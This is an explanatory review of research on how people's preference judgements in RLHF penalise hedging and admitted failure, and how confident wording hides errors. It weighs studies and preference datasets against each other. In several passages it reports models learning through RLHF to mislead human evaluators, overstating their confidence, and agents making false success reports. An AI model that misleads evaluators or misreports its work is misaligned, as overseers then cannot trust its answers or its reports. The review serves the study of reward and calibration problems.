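# Rater bias against hedging, uncertainty and admitted failure in preference data

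## How people's comparisons train a model, and what counts as hedging or admitting failure

Developers train many language models on people's judgements. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and after many thousands of these choices the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what people picked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since 2023 several research groups have reported that these judgements favour confident responses over hedged ones and over admissions that the model cannot help, and that confident wording makes factual errors harder to notice. If so, RLHF rewards a model for sounding surer than its accuracy warrants. Researchers disagree about how strong the preference is, where it comes from, and how much of language models' overconfidence it explains.

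Take the prompt "What is the capital of Vanuatu?" and four possible responses:

- "I'm certain it's Luganville."
- "It's Port Vila."
- "I'm not sure, but I think it's Port Vila."
- "I don't know the capital of Vanuatu."

A rater (many papers write "annotator") is a person paid or asked to judge model responses. If a model is asked for the capital of Vanuatu, a rater should rank the direct correct answer, "It's Port Vila", first. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) explicitly ranks a correct answer with doubt next, then a wrong answer with doubt, and a direct wrong answer last.

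"I don't know" does not appear in that order, and its place depends on how many points a wrong answer loses. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an admission earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above 0 only when p is above L/(1 + L). In a trivia game that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues ran for *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a player who relied on a wrong answer lost 1 point, so any answer more than 50% likely to be right was worth relying on. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes a prompt that sets the loss at 25 points, which raises the threshold to 25/26, or about 96%. A guess that is 80% likely to be right beats "I don't know" in the trivia game, but it is worth minus 4.2 points under the 25-point penalty.

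The rater probably doesn't know the capital of Vanuatu either. Unless she looks it up, she can only go by which response sounds surer.

### Collecting the comparisons

Preference data record which response to a prompt a rater chose or scored higher. Companies publish little about theirs. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, notes that as of 2026 no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. The largest recent public sets come from the chip maker NVIDIA, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how one was made.

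The researchers took prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations, generated a response to each with two of 17 models, and showed each pair to three to five raters. Raters scored the pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or marked neither response as valid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use a language model. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. The final dataset has 40,476 comparisons.

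Raters disagree a good deal, so for each pair Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed best, and discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which covers an earlier dataset in the same series, reports that agreement among raters was low at first and much better after similar pruning. Such pruning removes careless mistakes but not a preference that most raters share. If most of them dislike "I think", the discarded scores will tend to come from raters who didn't mind it.

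Under the written instructions, raters should generally prefer the response that addresses the problem when a question has a false premise, is ambiguous or has no definite answer. The instructions do not require confidence. But they exclude many prompts for which expressing doubt or admitting failure would be the best response. Raters skip tasks beyond the models' capability, such as summarising a web page the model cannot open, as well as anything that needs knowledge from after July 2024 and requests for medical, legal or financial advice. The remaining data probably contain few cases in which a response that expressed doubt or admitted failure could have won.

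Lambert points out that a "chosen" label means only that the response is better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

### From choices to a score

A reward model learns from preference data to predict which response raters would prefer, and developers then use its scores to train other models. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. The standard way to connect these numbers to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* dates to 1952:

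P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose 100 raters compare a plain answer, A, with a hedged one, B, and 55 choose A. The formula gives 0.55 when r(A) − r(B) equals the natural logarithm of 55/45, which is 0.20. A split of 75 to 25 corresponds to a gap of 1.10, and 90 to 10 to a gap of 2.20. The predicted choices depend only on the gap, so scores of 3.2 and 3.0 predict the same choices as scores of 0.2 and 0.

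Lambert's *Reward Modeling* explains that developers fit the reward model by making the choices people made as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected). This average is 0.693 when A and B have equal scores and 0.688 when the gap is 0.20. The improvement is tiny, and a single rater would probably not notice a lean of five votes in a hundred, but with enough data the fitted model will reflect it.

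Developers commonly reduce graded scores to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting, so a faint preference counts as much as a strong one. The single number r also combines every reason a rater might have had, so a gap of 0.20 could reflect clarity, brevity, accuracy or tone. Later training steers a model towards the higher score whatever the reason for it, which can turn a small lean among raters into a much larger tendency in the model.

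### Hedges, admissions, refusals and failure reports

A hedge is wording that lowers the stated confidence of a claim, such as "I think" or "perhaps". A strengthener raises it ("I'm certain"), and a plain statement has neither. The distinction comes from linguistics, where hedges are also called weakeners. Zhou and colleagues catalogued 105 hedging expressions and 76 strengtheners in the output of nine models from 2023.

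Readers take a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants only the opening words of an answer to a hard trivia question and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengtheners, and chose to look the answer up for about 90% of hedged openings. The group was small and entirely in the United States, but the result means that a model can sound certain simply by leaving out the hedge. Assertiveness is a looser notion that covers how confident and authoritative a whole response sounds to a reader.

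An admission of inability is a statement that the model cannot answer the question or do the task. A refusal on safety grounds follows from a policy, but it can use the same words. Under the rules that OpenAI (2025) publishes for its models, a proper reply to a user who asks for a confidential system message begins "I can't do that," even though the model has the text and a rule forbids releasing it. A model with no access to the text could give the same reply, and it would be literally true.

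Studies often group admissions of inability with excessive caution. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked raters whether a response refused a reasonable request, and their example, "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that", fits either case. Hedging also overlapped with refusal, as the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% when they instructed models to respond in a cautious and uncertain way. They removed the refusals before comparing error rates and report that their conclusions hold either way, but a study that kept refusals in would be measuring raters' dislike of missing answers along with their dislike of doubt.

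An agent is a model that carries out tasks of several steps with tools, for instance by editing and running code. A failure report is an agent's statement that work it attempted did not succeed, or succeeded only in part, such as "two of the twelve tests still fail". A false success report claims that the work succeeded when it did not. Both are claims about what happened, which someone can often check against a log, whereas "I think it's Port Vila" describes the model's confidence. Ordinary preference data contain little evidence about failure reports. The raters in Wang and colleagues' project skipped tasks that required a model to interact with files or software on its host computer, so a finding about hedges in chat may not carry over to agents.

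### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, stating 90% confidence in 50 answers and 60% in the other 50. It is well calibrated if 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are correct. If it stated 90% confidence in all 100 of the same answers, it would overstate its accuracy by 15 points, because only 75 are correct. Stating 75% throughout would match its overall accuracy, but a reader could no longer tell which answers to check.

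Developers can reward calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds to the usual reward for correctness a term based on the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% confidence and 0.33 for stating either 90% or 30%. The term penalizes understating confidence as much as overstating it by the same amount, and the model does best by stating the true probability.

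Most responses express confidence in words rather than percentages, and the words are a weak guide to whether the answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing, scoring 0.56 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### When a rating pattern is a bias

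Raters who mark down hedged answers are not necessarily biased, because some hedging is unnecessary. If a model names national capitals correctly 99% of the time but still opens with "I'm not sure, but", it prompts readers to check answers they could have relied on. Hedges are also weak evidence of error. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A rater with nothing else to go on will do better than chance by choosing the unhedged answer. So finding that hedged responses lose more often does not show whether raters dislike doubt or are sensibly guessing which answer is wrong.

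Comparing two versions of the same answer, one with a hedge and one without, avoids this problem. Fein and colleagues do this by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an otherwise identical response. Suppose the model is right on 60 of 100 questions. A rater who knew every answer and followed their ranking would choose the plain version for the 60 correct answers and the hedged version for the 40 wrong ones. The 55 to 45 split in the earlier example would therefore not be a sign of bias. But if raters chose the plain version 80 times, they must have preferred it for at least 20 wrong answers.

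Raters are biased against hedging if, when comparing two versions of the same answers, they favour the surer wording more often than the answers are right. By this test, a penalty for needless hedging is not a bias, because raters should nearly always prefer the plain version on questions the model nearly always gets right. A penalty for doubt that matches the model's real error rate is a bias. When researchers know which answers are wrong, they can apply a stricter test by checking whether raters prefer the hedged versions of those answers, as they should.

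Even with perfect raters, the format of the comparison may create some pressure towards overconfidence. Such raters know whether each answer is correct when they judge it, but the model could not tell its 60 correct answers from its 40 wrong ones, so its "I think" was equally justified on all of them. A reward model that could not tell them apart either would learn from the raters' choices to score plain wording 0.41 higher than hedged wording (the natural logarithm of 60/40).

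*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) defines bias differently, as a gap between a model's preferences and people's when researchers isolate a single feature such as length. This definition works well for finding faults in reward models, but it cannot reveal faults in raters because it takes their preferences as the standard.

Researchers have drawn four main views from the evidence. Confident wording may make raters miss errors. Raters may mark down doubt without rewarding certainty. People may object to not getting an answer rather than to candour itself. Or raters may matter less than reward models, automatic judges (language models prompted to grade responses in place of a person) and the way tests are scored. These views are partly compatible, and someone could hold all four but give them different weights. Researchers still dispute whether the preference for confidence persists when people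 can check the answer, whether it extends to an agent's report of failed work, and whether anyone can trace agents' false success reports back to it.

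## The view that confident wording makes raters miss errors

On this view, raters want correct answers and mark down the errors they notice, but they notice fewer when a response is worded confidently. A model trained on their choices can then benefit from stating wrong answers confidently, even if raters don't object to hedging. That benefit would disappear if raters caught errors often enough. The evidence comes mainly from experiments that Hosking and colleagues ran in 2023, with models of that year.

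### What the raters missed

Hosking and colleagues began by asking what a single quality score leaves out. They collected 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most written by four models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition or refusal of a reasonable request. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each kind of error took off the overall score. Refusal took off the most, while factual errors and misstatements of material in the prompt took off far less.

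The regression can't show that raters care little about the truth. The factual marks also came from crowdworkers, who agreed much less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and unreliable marks pull a regression weight towards zero. Even raters who care about the truth won't lower a score for an error they haven't noticed.

To test whether confident wording makes raters miss errors, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new responses with five models, adding an instruction before some of the prompts. One instruction told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. Two more varied the complexity of the language, and a baseline set had no extra instruction. Separate groups of raters, who never saw the instructions, judged quality,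 errors, and how assertive and complex each response was. Because the instructions might have changed how many mistakes the models made, the researchers also checked 300 responses themselves for each kind of error.

| Hidden instruction | Responses with a factual error, according to raters | According to the researchers | Raters' figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
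| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the responses where the researchers found the most. Misstatements of the prompt followed the same pattern. Raters reported them in 8.5% of cautious responses and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found them in 14.6% and 19.3%.

The raters were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned 60p for each pair of responses, twice the rate for a quality score. But the median rater made over £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

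### Why 9% is not a detection rate

The figures of 57% for cautious responses and 9% for assertive ones are not detection rates. Each is the percentage of responses that raters flagged as wrong divided by the percentage that were wrong. A detection rate is the share of wrong responses that raters flagged, and the two overall percentages don't show which responses those were. For example, if 25 of 100 responses are wrong and raters flag only two, both of them correct, the ratio is 8% but the detection rate is zero.

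Raters probably flagged factual errors in some correct responses. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some responses with the wrong prompt. Raters marked these down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although a true statement about sloe gin is still true when paired with a question about headphones. Their overall opinion of a response seems to have affected their marks on individual criteria. Some of the 7.1% for cautious responses may therefore reflect raters' dislike of weak answers.

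Combining the raters' marks lowers the ratio. The researchers took the majority verdict of four raters and counted an even split as half an error. If each rater independently spots an error 30% of the time, it counts as an error in the combined verdict only about 22% of the time. The baseline ratio of 21% is therefore compatible with raters who each caught 30% of the errors.

The researchers' own error rates also come from small samples. Their percentages match 12 wrong responses out of 59 at baseline, 6 out of 48 for the cautious instruction and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one. With so few responses, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 25% for cautious responses and from 15% to 37% for assertive ones, so it isn't clear that the assertive responses contained more mistakes. The difference in the ratio of flagged to wrong responses is more reliable. That ratio is only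 about a seventh for assertive responses even at their lowest plausible error rate, and more than a quarter for cautious responses even at their highest.

All of this assumes that the researchers were right about which responses contained errors. They put "expert" in quotation marks when describing their own labels and concede that these are not strictly unbiased. They knew the hypothesis, and they could have recognised an assertive response from its style and searched it harder for errors. Specialists with no stake in the result can be unreliable too. *DeepFact* (2026) tested PhD-level specialists by including claims whose truth was already known among those they had to verify, and concluded that expert verification was unreliable. Planting known errors in this way is also a better test of raters, because it doesn't depend on a second set of judges.

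### Tone and content

The hidden instructions changed the content of the responses as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater would have good reason to dislike that response. Hosking and colleagues also found fewer errors in the cautious responses, which they attribute to those responses being shorter and so containing fewer claims that could be wrong.

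The experiment excluded refusals, which were far more common among the cautious responses. If the models refused harder questions more often, this created another difference, because the remaining cautious responses answered easier questions. The experiment therefore shows that raters' error marks followed the style of a response rather than its accuracy, but it does not show how adding "I'm not sure" to an otherwise identical answer would affect those marks.

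Quality scores rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which causes which. The wording of their question adds to the problem, because raters scored how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a good answer is persuasive. Good answers may also sound more confident. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people perceived genuine answers as 9.5 points more confident than invented ones, compared with a gap of 45.6 points between definite answers and refusals. So some of the correlation probably arises because better answers seem more confident.

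### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who gave the odds that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. They thought that he knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had been right more often. Price and Stone called this a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and makes more correct judgements.

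Following the more confident person can be sensible. If one friend has heard good reports of a restaurant and the other knows nothing about it, both will eat better if they follow whoever sounds surer. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) traces this idea to a purely theoretical proposal by Thomas and McFadyen and tests it with real money at stake. Two students had to pick the same suspect from nine photographs after talking it over. One had a good likeness of the suspect and the other a poor one, and neither could see the other's picture. The student with the good likeness prevailed in 61% of trials and the other in 32%. With simple shapes instead of faces, the figures were 86% and 8%. The effect was similar when the pairs could only send instant messages, so it does not depend on tone of voice or eye contact.

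Deferring to the surer partner worked in those experiments because that partner usually had better evidence and both partners wanted the same result. Pulford and colleagues don't expect the heuristic to work on a used-car dealer's promises. It is also a problem with language models, because *Wrong with Confidence* found that sounding sure is a weak sign of being right.

People learn to discount overconfident speakers. In two experiments in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, a mistake could damage a confident witness's credibility more than an unconfident one's, because listeners considered whether the witness's confidence had matched what he knew. Listeners need a track record to do this, and raters who judge a mixture of 17 models, as in Wang and colleagues' project, have little chance to learn which ones are overconfident.

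The effect of confidence on persuasion also seems to be modest. In *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024) showed 1,018 people restaurant recommendations and found that certainty made them more persuasive, whether or not the writer was an expert. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a random reader of the certain version would be more persuaded than a random reader of the uncertain version about 55% of the time. A reward model could still learn from a difference this small.

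More confidence is not always more persuasive. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses shifted people's ratings but made fewer of them change sides. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected accusations the AI made confidently, which is the opposite of the mistake that worries Hosking and colleagues.

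It is unclear whether more thoughtful raters would resist confident wording. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation was fairly certain. But in Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoyed thinking hard seemed keener on the overconfident adviser.

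### How closely raters read

Relying on tone as a shortcut matters more when raters don't read to the end, because they can pick up a response's tone from its first sentence but miss a false claim in its last. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference comparisons, so raters had to move a mouse over the words to reveal them. Raters often chose before finishing. They skipped more words towards the end of a response, and more in the response they rejected (22 on average) than in the one they chose (16). Revealing words with a mouse is less natural than ordinary reading, and the researchers did not vary tone.

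Hosking and colleagues have some evidence that closer reading changes raters' scores. Their error raters also gave each response an overall score, after going through a list of possible errors. These scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the scores from raters who had only judged quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as a bias, since the list primes people to care about what is on it. For anyone collecting preference data, the list looks more like an easy way to improve ratings, though it only helps with errors the rater can find.

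### Later tests with planted errors

The closest replication fixes several weaknesses of the 2023 design. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) started from a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the conduct in a picture was morally acceptable. They planted an error in most of the texts by removing a necessary step, contradicting an earlier one or inventing a detail. Then they changed the tone by swapping only individual words, such as "possibly" for "definitely". Each of 800 American crowdworkers read one text and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

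Park's readers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Hosking and colleagues found a much larger effect in the same direction. Their raters reported less than a third as many errors in assertive responses as in cautious ones, while Park's readers reported four-fifths as many. Hedging by itself had little effect in Park's data, where the gap between hedged and neutral texts is well within the range of chance. Most of the difference between hedged and confident texts comes from the strengtheners.

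The percentages seem to include texts with no planted error, and readers flagged 15.5% of those texts. Some of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms under confident wording rather than more missed errors. But the researchers report that the drop was largest for missing steps, which were also the hardest errors to spot. Readers flagged 39% of missing steps, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of inventions.

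Tone hardly affected how much readers trusted the model or agreed with its verdict. This seems to count against the view, because preference data record what people like, not what they overlook, but the effect on trust may be too small for the study to detect. Readers who missed an error rated their trust in the model at 3.12 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.99 for those who spotted it. If spotting an error is what lowers trust, a drop of 10 percentage points in the share of readers who spot it would raise average trust by about 0.11. The actual gap between confident and hedged texts was 0.14, which a study of this size can't distinguish from zero. Whether a gap like that matters depends on how much training amplifies it.

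*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found a much larger effect on what people accept. Participants read the log of a puzzle game in which one player tells another where to place a piece, and decided whether to accept the latest move. Only 36% of the placements in these games were correct. Participants accepted 78.3% of the wrong moves when the message about the move was generic and 36.4% when it was hedged. A more detailed description of the move also lowered the figure, to 57.1%, so hedging may account for only about half of the drop. When the hedges depended on a measure of the player's uncertainty, participants still accepted 50.2% of wrong moves, and they didn't get better at telling right moves from wrong ones in the same way.

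*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that the problem also occurs in languages other than English. None of these newer studies collected preference data, though, so they show that confident wording makes people less suspicious but not that raters prefer it.

### Whether training exploits the weakness

Hosking and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have raised Llama 2's assertiveness by more than its quality. Among responses of equal quality, those from Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than those from the other models, and those from Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive. But Cohere had also tuned Command on human preference scores, by a different method, and the two models differ in size, data and maker. Two of the three authors also worked at Cohere. Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary,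 and it seems no stronger than that.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) makes a cleaner comparison, because it tests models before and after RLHF. After training, the models did no better at the tasks, but people judged their output less accurately. On programming problems, evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Evaluators also accepted more wrong answers as correct, and on question answering they more often did so with complete confidence. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that flaws in the original reward caused the problem. The results don't show how much of the effect came from confident wording, because the study also counted wrong answers that were convincing for other reasons, such as better-looking arguments and code.

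## The view that raters mark down doubt but do not reward certainty

Zhou and colleagues argue that raters prefer confident responses because they dislike doubt, not because they like certainty. In four preference datasets, hedges were more common in the texts raters rejected than in the ones they chose, but so were strengtheners such as "I'm certain". If Zhou and colleagues are right, a model that learns from these choices will learn to avoid "I think" without learning to add "I'm certain".

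Readers would notice little difference between a penalty for doubt and a reward for certainty, because they take plain statements as confident. The distinction matters more to developers, who need to stop rewarding bravado if raters like it, but need to reduce the penalty for justified doubt if raters only dislike doubt.

### Counting hedges in four datasets

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know why chat models from 2023 used more strengtheners than hedges, while versions of the same models from before RLHF did the reverse. They suspected the raters, so they searched the data used to train the reward model of OpenAssistant, an open-source project, for phrases from their lists of hedges and strengtheners. They searched both the chosen and rejected texts in four datasets: OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons (answers that models wrote with the help of web searches) and Summarize with Feedback (summaries),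 Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set (conversations with an assistant), and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise (responses to instructions).

| Type of phrase | Chosen texts that contain one | Rejected texts that contain one | Share of texts with such a phrase that raters chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% |

The last column follows from the other two. If raters ignored a phrase, they would choose half of the texts that contained it. Both kinds of phrase did slightly worse than that. The differences are statistically significant but small. In 1,000 comparisons, about 45 of the chosen texts contain a hedge, compared with 50 of the rejected ones.

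Zhou and colleagues also compared plain, strengthened and hedged text directly. Raters chose plain text 9% more often than strengthened text. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than strengthened text. The researchers had expected strengtheners to be more common in the chosen texts. They concluded that raters are biased against hedges but not towards certainty. They also noted that OpenAssistant's reward model gave hedged wording its lowest scores.

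Their figures give stronger support to the claim that raters don't reward strengtheners than to the claim that raters penalize hedges in particular. Strengthened text and hedged text both lost to plain text by 9%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two kinds of text that lose to a third by the same margin should split evenly against each other, yet hedged text lost to strengthened text by 8%. No single set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three results, perhaps because each comparison draws on a different mix of prompts. The 8% gap is the main evidence that raters mark down doubt more than emphatic certainty.

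Zhou and colleagues also did not show that these choices made the models overconfident, because they did not train a model on the four datasets and check whether it hedged less.

### Why assertive responses can still score higher

Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with assertiveness, which seems to contradict the view that raters don't reward certainty. But their raters judged the tone of whole responses, whereas Zhou and colleagues counted phrases. Under the phrase count, a response that gives firm advice in every sentence is classed as plain text unless it contains a phrase such as "I am certain", so the count leaves out most of what makes one response sound more authoritative than another.

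Strengtheners also can't make a statement sound much surer, because participants in the trivia game relied on plain openings about as often as on strengthened ones. Raters who simply prefer whatever sounds more confident would therefore penalise hedges heavily but give strengtheners almost no bonus over plain text. Zhou and colleagues interpret a similar pattern as a dislike of doubt, but their counts can't rule out a general preference for confidence. The small penalty for strengtheners could come from a separate dislike of phrases like "I'm 100% certain", which sound odd in an ordinary answer.

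Even if raters slightly dislike strengtheners, these words might help a model by making raters miss more of its mistakes. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, words like "definitely" made readers less likely to report an error, while hedges made little difference.

### Whether the doubt was justified

Zhou and colleagues built their phrase lists from models' answers to multiple-choice questions, mostly after prompts that asked for a level of certainty. They refined the lists until the matches were more than 90% accurate on those answers, and they warn that other researchers may need to adapt them for different text. The lists may be less accurate on conversations and summaries, where the same phrases can have other meanings. For example, "it is possible", the third most common hedge in the models' answers, expresses no doubt in "it is possible to freeze bread". "I know", the third most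 common strengthener, expresses sympathy in "I know this is hard for you".

False matches like these probably occur about as often in chosen texts as in rejected ones, so they would hide part of any real penalty. Other matches could exaggerate the penalty, because the hedge list includes "I don't know", and a response that says only that is admitting inability, not hedging an answer. The count also treats all hedges alike, although participants in the trivia game relied on "I think it's" 44% of the time and on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4%.

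A more serious problem is that Zhou and colleagues didn't control for whether the responses were correct. In their own tests, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. Suppose the preference data had the same error rates, and a rater always chose a right answer over a wrong one and otherwise chose at random. If the errors in the two answers were independent, she would choose the strengthened answer about 60% of the time, a lead of 21 points, without any bias. Zhou and colleagues found a lead of only 8%.

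This calculation means that a gap of 8% or 9% is not enough to establish a bias without a paired comparison like the one Fein and colleagues made, in which all five reward models preferred the unhedged version of a wrong answer. It doesn't show that raters were too kind to hedges, because many of the prompts ask for advice or a summary and have no single right answer, and raters often can't tell which answer is right.

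Developers can also ask for judgements that take correctness into account. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a scoring prompt for whether a response's confidence matches its correctness. It puts a response that contains mistakes but says precisely where it might be wrong in the same category as one that is correct and confident, and puts a response with subtle mistakes and only general doubt in a different one. This is a better standard than counting hedges, but whoever applies it has to know the right answer.

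Zhou and colleagues attribute the choices in all four datasets to human annotators, but they don't explain who or what labelled the synthetic one. If a model chose the preferred responses in that dataset, part of the apparent human penalty came from the model. The paper also reports only pooled figures, so a single large dataset could account for most of the gap.

### Later audits, dataset by dataset

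Newer methods don't need a list of phrases. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to find how paired responses differ, then tested which differences predicted raters' choices. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference with an average of four out of 32 possible features. A language model described each feature in words, and another checked the description against 300 further pairs. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning when length was held constant.

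Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. The features closest to hedging or certainty had quite different effects in four of them:

| Dataset | Feature | Effect on win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
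| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the individual instead of giving a definite recommendation | +1 | 12% |

An effect of −14 points means a response with the feature wins about 43% of the time against a response without it. Movva and colleagues think the result for Helpful and Harmless supports Zhou and colleagues, who used the same dataset. Movva and colleagues worry that a model could learn from this data to avoid expressing any uncertainty, when it should learn to give a helpful answer where it can.

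But this feature combines doubt with deflection. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, they found a similar feature, which the language model described as expressing confusion or lack of knowledge in place of a substantive answer. Such a response gives no answer, so it can't be hedging one. The feature appears in 23% of the comparisons, while only about 5% of the texts in Zhou and colleagues' pooled data contain a listed hedge. It probably covers much more than hedging, so we can't infer from the 14-point penalty how much raters dislike "I think it's Port Vila".

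Reddit is the clearest case of people favouring certainty, but the data are comments and the votes they received from other users, so they reflect what people like in each other's writing rather than in a chatbot's. The result also can't separate a reward for certainty from a penalty for doubt. If unqualified comments beat qualified ones by 8 points, either could explain the gap. Zhou and colleagues could at least try to separate them because they had a third category, plain text.

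PRISM, a collection of conversations about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, comes closest to showing a preference for caution. Raters marked down definitive opinions and favoured a neutral tone, but they also marked down responses that declined to express any opinion, by 14 points. They seem to have wanted a model to engage with the subject without taking a side. However, a neutral account of the abortion debate may contain no doubt about the facts.

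The penalty for hedging in the Community Alignment data is close to zero. The prompts often ask for advice, and "it depends on your budget" may be the most accurate answer to a question about holidays.

These results concern only subjective questions, because Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. They expected correctness to dominate raters' choices on such prompts, and their embeddings probably couldn't detect it. Removing these prompts avoids the main flaw in Zhou and colleagues' counts, but it leaves out the questions on which a hedge can be clearly justified or clearly needless. The effects are also correlations, so raters may have been responding to something else that tends to accompany a feature.

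### Confident wording and votes on Chatbot Arena

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, found what looks like the opposite of Zhou and colleagues' result. They studied 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two responses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked which response showed each of 40 traits more, and the researchers compared those marks with the votes. Making more confident statements scored +0.10, while acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. The highest score, for structured formatting, was +0.17.

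The score that Findeis and colleagues call strength multiplies two quantities, so a score twice as large for confidence does not mean that voters reward confidence twice as much as they punish doubt. The first quantity is how much the votes agree with the trait beyond chance, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the second is the share of comparisons in which the trait distinguishes the two responses. Suppose the responses differ in admitted uncertainty in only 10% of comparisons. A strength of −0.05 would then mean that the more uncertain response won just 25% of those. If they differ in confidence in half of the comparisons, a strength of +0.10 would mean that the more confident response won 60% of those. In this example voters punish doubt much more than they reward confidence, even though the score for doubt is closer to zero.

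The confidence trait is also hard to measure. Two of the researchers labelled 101 comparisons by hand, and when both thought the trait applied, they agreed on which response was more confident only 67% of the time. They agreed every time on which response refused. Gemini also tended to mark the more factually correct response as the more confident one. Findeis and colleagues suggest that this link is often real but Gemini may exaggerate it. Raters' apparent preference for confident responses may therefore partly reflect a preference for correct ones.

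Findeis and colleagues report that confidence was similarly popular in PRISM, where Movva and colleagues found that raters disfavored responses giving definitive opinions. Both findings can be true because a response can state firmly that people disagree about abortion and explain why, without endorsing either side.

A comparison of two models suggests that admitting uncertainty mattered little next to other traits. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while a different, experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two and found that the Arena version was far more verbose (a strength of 0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95), but barely less willing to acknowledge uncertainty (−0.03). If Meta tuned that version to win votes, which the comparison can't establish, it changed verbosity and enthusiasm far more than expressions of doubt.

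### Vagueness is a different fault

A dislike of hedging is easy to confuse with a dislike of vagueness. *What's In My Human Feedback?* found a feature in Helpful and Harmless for responses that reply vaguely or ask questions instead of giving a substantive answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* isolates vagueness by having a model rewrite responses. One instruction is to make a response broader, covering many aspects without enough detail on any. Another is to make it more precise at roughly the same length, by going deeper into a single aspect.

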